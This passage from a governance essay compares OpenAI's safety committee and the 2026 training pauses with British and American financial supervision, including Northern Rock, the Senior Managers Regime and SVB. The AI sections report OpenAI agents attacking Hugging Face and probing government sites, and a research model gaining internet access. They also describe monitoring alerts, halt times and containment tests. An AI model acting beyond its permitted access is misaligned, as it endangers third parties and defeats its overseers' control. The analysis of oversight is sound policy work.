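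The teams below the committee kept changing too. OpenAI reorganised its research, safety and policy teams that same September and restructured the whole company a year later. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

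This history gives some support to prescribing a committee. The committee that the attorneys general required in 2025 kept its place, chair and powers through whatever happened to the preparedness team in 2026, and nobody had to amend the conditions. The conditions lasted because they prescribed only selected parts of OpenAI's safety structure. If they had also required the head of preparedness to brief the committee every month, OpenAI and the two states might now be arguing about whether that post was still the same job as in 2025.

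A safety committee can remain in place, though, while decisions move to other bodies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. The AI Office's natural point of contact is therefore a different board from the one that Delaware and California shaped.

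The committee's role in approving rules may also have shrunk. In 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". The 2026 framework requires the company only to present material updates to the committee and the Irish board "for oversight", while the legal department runs the process. The committee may still have a veto under its contract with the company, but the framework does not mention one. On general governance, the framework commits to "structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", which a company could hardly breach without also breaking some other law. The attorneys general negotiated much firmer commitments than California gets from the governance clause of SB 53.

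### The pauses of August and September 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a broader slowdown, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold for longer. Besides the attack, OpenAI cited the possibility that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

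OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company released Astra with extra safeguards within days. On 20 September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months.

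The public does not know what part, if any, the committee played in either pause. OpenAI's August announcement describes the new monitoring system in detail, including which teams receive an urgent alert, but does not mention the committee. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese report of 10 September, describes the committee as having the final say on releases, including Astra's. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents and that OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position.

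The committee might have ordered the pauses, approved them, or heard about them afterwards. OpenAI could have met every condition in the table in any of these cases. Bonta's office can ask about this at a quarterly meeting, but a supervisor would learn more from a dated record of what the committee received and decided. A licence could require such a record without changing the committee.

Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for a board of four or five part-time directors. Under the August system, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The directors could approve this rule in advance, check afterwards whether staff had followed it, and decide whether the paused activity should restart. An inspector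 assessing whether the committee influences decisions might begin with the restarts, because there is time to consult it and commercial pressure favours going ahead.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September, between the two pauses. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. The conditions did not require OpenAI to appoint anyone with this expertise or these views. Christiano also argued that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is close to an argument for outcome-based requirements,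 made by a member of a prescribed committee.

### What OpenAI chose for itself in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, staff use, and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases.

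None of these arrangements comes from the attorneys general's conditions. The conditions determine who sits on which body and with what authority, while OpenAI's arrangements mostly concern what has to happen to a model before it moves to the next stage. The review before staff use also applies at a stage that the committee's express power over releases does not cover, when a model may already have access to the company's systems even though no customer has seen it.

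One of the new safeguards is easy to measure. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a figure that 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) put in its headline. A supervisor could test this with a stopwatch, but the time before the order probably matters more. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up something worrying, and then gave staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those targets still apply, the longest permitted delay is

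30 min + 30 min + 35 s = 3,635 s

and the 35 seconds make up about 1% of it. Even this leaves out any time before the monitoring notices. For one kind of event the company has removed the human delay: if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

Safety cases are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared on 28 September during the second pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, safety cases can become a formality, as Britain's Nimrod aircraft showed, so a lot depends on who has the authority to reject them. The committee would be a natural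 choice to hold that authority for the most dangerous runs, provided that its members had enough time and technical help.

OpenAI can also change these arrangements on its own. It must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but a change to the review stages might not count as one. If OpenAI added the review to its SB 53 framework, California could enforce it, but only until OpenAI removed it.

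In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that an outside test had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. An inspection of the company's committees would not have shown these gaps. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would work inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who can talk to staff may learn about stalled warnings as well as technical faults. However, a supervisor would not want to depend on this access, because the assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation.

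### Doubts about independence

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. The committee's silence over the 2026 pauses leaves that criticism unanswered. The committee's power may have an effect even if it is never visibly used, since managers who expect a refusal may fix a model before they ask for approval. But outsiders could not distinguish such a committee from one that approved everything.

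The overlap between the two boards is a further reason for doubt. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. All the others may serve on both, so most of the committee's members could also be directors of the company they oversee. California's memorandum requires the company's audit, pay and nominations committees to consist solely of independent directors, but has no such rule for the Safety and Security Committee. It does require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to the mission, delivered by the company's chief compliance officer together with outside lawyers.

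The nonprofit has its own financial conflict of interest. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that it owns about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Delaying a profitable model for a long time could reduce the nonprofit's wealth along with other shareholders', which is presumably why the conditions exclude financial interests from safety decisions. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, which reported the story, asked what would protect the nonprofit's independence.

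A later dispute raised the question of whether staff can reach the committee. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee and two other bodies. All three had worked on safety, and Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They denied working with outsiders beyond their mandates and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of an employment dispute, but if they are right about that fear, the committee has lost some of the information it needs most, and the right to attend board meetings will not replace it.

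The attorneys general answered the critics mainly by promising to enforce the terms. In a September 2025 letter to OpenAI's board, reported by MLex, they wrote that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". After the deal, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, and Jennings said Delaware was "not shy to go into the courtroom", in remarks that Not For Private Gain collected.

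California opened an investigation in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, and Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the accusation that OpenAI built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users adequately. Because that accusation concerns how well the company controlled its models, OpenAI could be held responsible for the attack even if it had kept its committee exactly where the two states required.

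## British financial regulation: from principles to named responsibilities

The conditions on OpenAI apply to one company and have been in force for about a year. British financial regulators have overseen thousands of firms for much longer, and they have changed their approach. Before the financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set outcomes and let firms choose the means. Its successors make firms name the person responsible for each important part of the business.

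### Outcomes from the regulator, means from the firm

In April 2007 the FSA published a paper on what it called "more principles-based regulation". *Principles matter, FSA says*, a report on a conference the following month, quotes this definition: "regulating with the emphasis on principles and high-level rules, not prescription of processes". The FSA would state the results it wanted, and senior managers would work out how to achieve them. According to Compliance Week, the FSA argued that many senior managers could not understand a regime of thousands of rules, and it expected the change to move key decisions up to the board.

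*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) gives the FSA's other reasons for favouring principles: detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the misselling of financial products, outcome-based requirements would adapt better to a fast-changing market, and a long rulebook led firms to focus on the letter of the rules. Schuett and colleagues make a similar case for starting with principles in AI regulation.

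The FSA's handbook ran to several thousand pages, with eleven general principles above the detailed rules. Principle 3 required a firm to organise its affairs responsibly and effectively, with adequate risk management systems. This closely resembles a licence condition requiring "effective risk governance", and the FSA enforced the principle. In 2005 it fined Citigroup £4 million and took back £9.96 million of profit for breaching Principle 3 and the principle on care and diligence, although no specific rule prohibited what the firm's traders had done. Five traders in London had built a program that sent sell orders for government bonds to many European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices and disrupted several markets for days.

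Black takes the case to show that principles let a regulator act against conduct that rule-writers did not foresee. Frontier AI developers will also do things that no legislator imagined. But the FSA acted only after the damage, when the weakness in Citigroup's controls was obvious. It is much harder to judge a firm's risk management before anything has gone wrong.

### Why firms ask for rules

Black thinks principles work only under demanding conditions. The regulator and firms must work closely together and trust each other, firms must want to do more than the minimum, and the regulator must explain its goals clearly and enforce the principles predictably. Trust is the most awkward condition because principles are supposed to build it but also depend on it.

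Black describes several resulting paradoxes, and the one that matters most for a licence concerns guidance. A firm that has to decide what a principle means may decide wrongly, so it asks the regulator to be more specific. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel's *The Practitioner Panel welcomes FSA paper on Principles-based regulation* records that the industry was already asking in 2006 what the FSA expected of it. The FSA set six goals under its principle on treating customers fairly and published examples of good and poor practice. Compliance staff and their lawyers then searched officials' speeches for hints, while consultants sold broadly similar systems to many firms. Black had no detailed research on what happened inside those firms, but thought it reasonable to expect their practices to converge. A principle meant to allow variety could then work much like a detailed rule that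 nobody had formally adopted.

The European Commission's checklist for allocating responsibilities under the EU code of practice may be an early sign of the same drift in AI.

Principles are also hard to enforce. If the regulator punishes every firm that misjudges what a principle requires, firms will insist on detailed rules. If it rarely punishes anyone, the principles lose credibility, and firms will complain of retrospective punishment when it acts against a practice it has tolerated for years.

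Principles also depend on a firm's compliance staff, who have to exercise judgement and win arguments with colleagues. A detailed rule helps them refuse requests because they can point to it. Black cites a PwC survey in which 30% of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant hurdle. A risk officer at an AI company might have the same trouble, and would find it easier to defend a licence requirement for two weeks of testing than a personal judgement that the company's governance isn't effective yet.

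Finally, firms may start to decide whether to comply by weighing the cost of complying against the chance and consequences of getting caught. That would undermine the more ethical culture that principles are supposed to encourage.

Black recommends general principles with detailed rules beneath them in some areas, rather than going back to detailed rules, which leave gaps and contradict each other as they multiply. Certainty comes from a shared understanding of what a requirement means, whether it is broad or precise. A supervisor and a handful of frontier developers could probably reach that understanding faster than the FSA could with an entire industry, if they talked often enough.

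### Northern Rock

In September 2007, five months after the FSA's paper, the Bank of England had to rescue Northern Rock with emergency lending. Northern Rock had financed its mortgages largely by borrowing on financial markets, which stopped lending that summer. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that eighteen months earlier an FSA panel had placed Northern Rock under the lightest supervisory regime and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three.

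The FSA told its internal auditors to examine its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007, and published a summary in March 2008. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) lists the main failings, which included:

- Supervisors did not press the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model as markets changed.
- The supervisors' own managers did not adequately check the quality and rigour of their work.
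- The FSA assigned too few people to supervise the bank directly.

Supervisors also left key meetings unrecorded, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, adds that the auditors could not fully establish what had happened before the formal review of February 2006. Poor records are a serious defect under an outcome-based regime. A supervisor can recheck the membership of a prescribed committee later, but can review an earlier judgement that a bank's risk management was sound only if someone wrote down the reasons.

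The longer interval between reviews probably mattered less than the attention it received suggests, because even on the old two-year cycle the next major review would have been due in early 2008, several months after the rescue. The FSA lacked regular contact with the bank between reviews, with someone asking how it would fund itself if it could no longer borrow from the markets.

### A failed design or thin supervision

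One explanation is that the design failed because banks cannot be trusted to choose their own means. The other is that the FSA never put enough effort into testing whether banks were achieving the outcomes.

The FSA preferred the second explanation. On the day it released the audit, its board reaffirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation" (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). Hector Sants, the chief executive, admitted that the supervision of Northern Rock had been unacceptable, but said it was "impossible to judge" whether this affected the outcome (full statement in Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

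The audit mostly supports the FSA on this point. Unrecorded meetings and missing staff would weaken supervision under any kind of rule. The parliamentary Treasury Committee, whose report Black quotes, found a "substantial failure of regulation", but it severely criticised the FSA's risk-based model, which determined how much attention each firm received. A regulator with detailed rules could have neglected Northern Rock in the same way. Black (2010) also observes, in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, that detailed rules did not do much better in the crisis.

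However, the design may have encouraged the neglect. The FSA held that boards and managers were primarily responsible for their firms, which gave supervisors a reason to leave an apparently successful bank alone. The Turner Review, which the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, published in March 2009, took this view, tracing the regulator's approach to a belief that markets generally correct themselves and that senior managers are better placed than regulators to judge risk. Supervisors had therefore concentrated on firms' systems and processes, and Turner wanted them to examine business models, strategies and outcomes much more intensively.

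Sants moved in the same direction that month. Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation* reported him saying that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". He favoured checking directly how a firm treats its customers, through branch visits and mystery shopping, over detailed reviews of management information. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an unannounced drill with a made-up warning.

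Thin supervision is the better-supported explanation, although one bank's collapse cannot prove it. The two explanations are connected, because supervisors have more to do under outcome-based requirements but can more easily justify doing less. In April 2007 the National Audit Office (2007) called staff "the crucial ingredient" because they would have to make more judgements. It noted that the FSA was investing £50 million over three years in improvements, including staff effectiveness, but most of that money came too late for Northern Rock. A government that writes an outcome-based licence for AI developers should therefore have the supervisors in place before the licence takes effect.

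### The Senior Managers Regime

In 2013, after the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere" and wanted each important responsibility assigned to an individual.

By then two new bodies had replaced the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. Together with the Treasury they created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022)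 describes the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

The table sets out the main parts, based on the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

| Part | What regulators fix | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management functions | A list of top roles, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee, whose holders need a regulator's approval | The candidates, and the organisation beneath them |
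| Prescribed responsibilities | Subjects that must belong to a senior manager, such as culture, whistleblowing and outsourcing | Which senior manager takes each one |
| Statements of responsibilities | A document for each senior manager, listing that person's duties | How to divide the duties |
| Responsibilities map | One document describing the firm's management and governance | Most of the arrangements it describes |
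| Duty of responsibility | Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business, including when they delegate | The steps |

The requirements in the first two rows are prescriptive, but they mostly prescribe who is accountable for what, with little on how committees work or who reports to whom. One exception is that the head of finance must report directly to the board on the firm's financial affairs. The regime makes the chairs of the audit, risk and pay committees personally accountable but does not specify how those committees should be set up, whereas American bank rules prescribe a risk committee in some detail.

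The duty to take reasonable steps is closer to an outcome-based requirement. The PRA considers the firm's size and complexity, how the manager arranged and monitored any delegation, and how long the manager had been in the job. A manager can therefore comply even if something goes badly wrong. The duty also makes "I didn't know" a weaker excuse, because the regulator can ask what the manager did to find out.

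The EU code of practice spreads four responsibilities across levels of a company, while the British regime goes further and assigns duties to particular people. An executive of a parent company who has significant influence over the regulated firm can also count as one of the firm's senior managers. A similar rule would be useful for AI developers that belong to larger groups, where the parent may make the decision to release a model.

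The regime can respond quickly to new risks. When the PRA became concerned about crypto assets and algorithmic trading, it issued guidance on senior managers' responsibilities for them without new legislation. In a survey for the evaluation, 72% of firms found such requests helpful. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". A supervisor of AI developers could ask the same question on learning that models had acquired a new dangerous capability. But these requests accumulate, and by 2020 the PRA wanted to limit their growth and publish an inventory of them. The pressure towards detail that Black described therefore also affects a regime based on named people.

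### Evidence on the regime

For the evaluation, the PRA surveyed 140 of the firms it regulates, and 120 replied. Among the staff who run the regime in those firms, 96% said it had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, as did 94% of the senior managers who answered. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

The survey's main weakness is that firms were answering their own regulator, which the PRA acknowledges calls for caution, and that the people answering were those responsible for making the regime work. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms that the PRA regulates. The sample's size matters less, since the 96% would still have been about 81% if all 20 firms that did not reply had disagreed.

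A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more independent because it asked bank employees. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime may not have caused all of the rise, because the survey population also widened and there was no comparison group without the regime.

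In the PRA's survey, 94% of firms said that handovers between senior staff had improved, but only 47% said that whistleblowing procedures had, even though whistleblowing is a prescribed responsibility. The whistleblowing figure matters more for an AI developer, because a junior engineer is often the first to notice a danger. Half of the firms also thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk. More caution might be welcome at a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but some firms attributed the increase to uncertainty about what they needed to document, which suggests that managers were partly protecting themselves.

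Enforcement has been sparse. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and the evaluation in late 2020, when 16 of the investigations were still open. The completed cases mainly concerned breaches of older standards, because investigations take years. Firms must also tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. The PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers in about four and a half years, roughly one for every 490 senior posts, a number it called "modest".

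The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly for supervision, not punishment, and its control over appointments fits that description. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications and formally rejected none, but firms withdrew 98. Some may have done so after the PRA signalled informally that it would refuse. A licence for AI developers could give a supervisor the same power over the appointment of a head of risk, which it could use before any harm had occurred.

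The evaluation measured whether people accept responsibility, which is a proxy for good risk governance. None of these figures shows that banks have become less likely to fail.

### Paperwork and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The most common criticism of the regime is that its documents become an end in themselves. A firm can keep its responsibilities map up to date without anyone consulting it when making decisions. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms complain about having to revise statements of responsibilities for temporary delegations, interim cover and small changes to reporting lines. They also say the statements duplicate parts of their own governance documents.

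The PRA answers that firms should not regard statements and maps "simply as regulatory returns", because they belong to the firm's own governance. This is how firms ought to use the documents, which doesn't show that they do. There is some evidence that they do, since 79% of firms said the regime had made board responsibilities clearer. A supervisor could test whether a firm uses its map by choosing a recent incident and asking the person named on the map as responsible when they found out and what they did. If that person learned of the incident from the supervisor, the firm is not using the map to govern itself.

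The criticism that the regime is box-ticking is strongest for certification. Each year, firms must assess whether staff below senior manager level who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs, and give a certificate to those who are. Several respondents told the Treasury that the certificate was a formality. A minority thought that the process supported a culture of accountability and that scrapping it could lead to inconsistent standards.

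The government and the two regulators now aim to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. One reason is economic, as the change is part of a strategy for growth and competitiveness. The Treasury also argues that a decade of experience shows several statutory requirements do not improve governance or conduct.

The first changes took effect in April 2026. Under the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), a firm may wait up to six months after a significant change before submitting a new statement or map, and if it has made several changes, it need only send the latest version. It must still keep the documents up to date "at all times", a phrase the PRA refused to delete. The rule is sensible for an insurer that reorganises every few years, but a frontier AI developer might reorganise twice in six months, and its supervisor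 might never see the structure under which it released a model. A licence that copied the rule should require developers to keep every version.

The PRA also gave firms more time to fill unexpected vacancies. Someone can stand in for a senior manager without approval as long as the firm applies within 12 weeks, but the stand-in must now follow the same conduct rules. The PRA also cut its median time for deciding on senior manager applications from 62 days to 28. Approval delays would matter at AI companies, where senior people often leave at short notice.

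A second round of proposals followed on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year. The regulators would also vet fewer senior appointments in advance, and for some roles the firm would assess the candidate itself and then notify the regulators. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed. The Treasury's plan partly guards against this. Regulators could still require particular firms to seek approval in advance, and people appointed by notification would have the same duties as other senior managers.

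Parts of this reform have to wait for Parliament. After the crisis, when confidence in financial regulators was low, legislators wrote the certificates, the rules on statements and the duty to report disciplinary action into statute, so regulators could not remove them when they proved burdensome. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the necessary changes are now in a Financial Services and Markets Bill. The government intends to move most of this detail into rulebooks that the regulators can amend after consultation. Lawmakers who distrust a new AI regulator will be tempted to write the details into statute too, and might then need another act to correct them.

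## American banks: a prescribed risk committee and a test of effectiveness

British regulators let a bank design its own risk committee and hold the chair personally accountable for it. American rules fix much of the committee's design for large banks. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was subject to these rules when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises compliance with the rules, and it has also made one bank, Wells Fargo, prove that its governance worked. Wells Fargo could not grow for more than seven years, until the Federal Reserve accepted that its governance had improved.

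### What the rule requires and when it reached SVB

The main rule covers bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $100 billion in assets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), each must have a risk committee that meets these conditions:

- It reports directly to the board.
- It meets at least once a quarter and keeps full records, including of its decisions.
- Its chair is a director who has not worked for the company in the previous three years.
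- At least one member has experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms.
- It reviews a report from the chief risk officer at least once a quarter.

The committee also needs a written charter. Overseeing risk must be its "sole and exclusive function" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), so a bank cannot give the work to its audit committee.

The chief risk officer must have suitable experience and report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. A parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, for companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, requires the same two reporting lines and also requires that the officer's pay be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. Reporting to both makes sense because a chief executive could silence a risk officer who reported to nobody else, and an officer who reported only to the committee might hear of risky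 plans too late.

A supervisor can check most of this in an afternoon with a list of directors and a calendar of meetings. Deciding whether someone's experience is suitable takes more judgement.

SVB's assets rose from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the *Key Takeaways* from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The review's *Executive Summary* reports that SVB's average assets crossed $100 billion in June 2021, but that the enhanced standards for banks of that size, which include the committee rule, applied to it only from July 2022. Until 2018 the threshold for closer supervision had been $50 billion. The Federal Reserve doubled it after Congress relaxed the law, and the higher threshold delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

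If a firm grows at a rate g each year and a rule applies T years after the firm crosses the threshold, the firm will by then be (1 + g)^T times the threshold size. SVB grew by about 72% a year between 2019 and 2021, so at that pace each year of delay multiplied its size by about 1.7. A licence for AI developers could have the same problem if it used a threshold for computing power and then allowed a long transition. California's SB 53 partly avoids this by covering companies as soon as they begin to train a large enough model.

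### A committee that knew about the risk

SVB took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives the figures. At the end of 2022, SVB had unrealised losses of $15.2 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against equity of $15.5 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for $100 billion more the day after, when California closed the bank. The expected loss to the deposit insurance fund was about $16.1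 billion.

SVB measured this risk by estimating the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities, then recalculating the figure for a sudden change in interest rates. The bank had set a limit on how far the figure could fall, and it had exceeded that limit on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the risk committee received reports of these breaches, but there is no evidence that the full board did. The board's own statement of how much risk it would accept used only a short-term measure of interest income. The committee reported directly to the board, as the rule required, but apparently did not tell it about the breaches.

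Managers responded to the breaches mostly by changing the model. In April 2022 they assumed that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer, which reduced the measured risk without removing any risk from the balance sheet. They did much the same with the stress test for liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash. At the end of August 2022 the test showed a shortage of roughly $18 billion over 30 days, and in October managers adopted new assumptions that cut the cash required by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why they did so. Whatever the reason, a firm that controls the measurement can game numerical limits as easily as rules about committees.

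SVB also lacked a chief risk officer for most of 2022. After an examination early that year, the bank and its supervisors concluded that the chief risk officer at the time did not have enough experience for a large bank. The officer stepped down in April, and the search for a successor lasted until December. Fortune (2023), citing a bank filing, reports that the officer formally left in October and that the successor took over in January 2023. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new to the bank, ran risk management.

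Supervisors saw that the vacancy broke the rule. After consulting the Federal Reserve Board's staff, they decided not to cite the breach because the bank was actively looking for someone suitable. The decision is defensible. SVB was in breach because it had removed an officer whom everyone considered underqualified, and punishing every vacancy would give firms a reason to keep weak officers in place. Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief at a Citigroup division, says in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his own post had been empty for eight months before he took it. A licence could address the problem by requiring a named deputy who takes over with full powers on the first day of a vacancy.

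The table compares SVB's main failings with what an inspector could learn from posts and reporting lines alone.

| Failing at SVB | Would a check of the structure find it? |
|---|---|
| No chief risk officer for about eight months | Yes, and supervisors did |
| A previous chief risk officer without large-bank experience | Only if the inspector judged that person's record |
| Directors without large-bank experience | In part; the rule asks for one experienced committee member |
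| Broken limits reported to the committee, with no evidence that the full board knew | No; the reporting line existed |
| Assumptions changed after the bank exceeded its limits | No |
| Senior managers' pay that ignored risk | No; the rule on pay concerns only the chief risk officer |
| Internal auditors who found faults but lacked the standing to get them fixed | No |

The vacancy was the clearest breach, but it probably did less harm than several of the others. SVB's investments in bonds and similar securities had already grown from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, while the bank still had a risk officer. The vacancy may have mattered more when the bank removed its protection against rising interest rates, because a permanent officer might have objected. The bank began removing it in March 2022, while the old risk officer was leaving, and removed the rest in July, when it had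 no risk officer. Statistical studies of many banks are a better guide than one failure to whether a strong risk officer usually makes a difference.

SVB's preparations for the rule also came to focus on compliance. The bank hired consultants in 2020 to compare its practices with the enhanced standards and help close the gaps, but the board, managers and risk officer did not realise that the programme was ineffective until supervisors began to find problems in late 2021. Internal documents from August 2022 still listed gaps. To reviewers, the documents seemed to be about satisfying the standards and answering supervisors' criticisms, with little about the risks the bank was running.

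### Thirty-one findings and no order

When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve. A finding is a formal notice that the bank must correct something. Supervisors had therefore noticed a great deal, but they were slow to act on it:

- **March 2019:** supervisors wrote that SVB still needed significant efforts to bring its risk management up to standard. They rated its management satisfactory.
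- **May 2021:** they described managers as reactive in identifying some risks, and again rated management satisfactory.
- **November 2021:** a new, larger team issued six findings on liquidity. The Board's staff let the team postpone that year's rating so that it could collect enough evidence for a downgrade.
- **May 2022:** the team found the board's oversight, the risk programme and internal audit all inadequate.
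- **August 2022:** it downgraded the bank's management and governance, the first downgrade of any kind since 2017.
- **March 2023:** SVB failed before supervisors had delivered an informal enforcement agreement that had taken them more than seven months to prepare.

Much of the delay was due to the bank's profits. Supervisors kept the satisfactory rating in 2021 because the bank was performing well and its weaknesses had not yet caused losses, which the Federal Reserve calls "a backward-looking perspective". A frontier AI developer with growing revenue and no accidents would falsely reassure its supervisor in the same way.

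The supervisors also had fewer resources than the bank's growth called for. Scheduled hours of supervision at SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure in those years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one. No formal policy required this, and the reviewers found the effect of this pressure on SVB hard to judge.

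By May 2022 supervisors had enough evidence to take stronger action. The review suggests that they could have sought an enforcement action that limited SVB's risk-taking, required more reports to the board, or made the bank hire an outside reviewer while it corrected its governance. Instead, SVB operated below the expected standard for more than a year, and the only immediate consequence was more correspondence with its supervisors.

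These conclusions come from a supervisor's review of its own work. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says that staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the review in less than seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight. The inspector general, who took until September, reached similar conclusions about the board, the weak lines of defence and the late downgrades, which makes the main findings more credible.

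### Wells Fargo: no growth without proof

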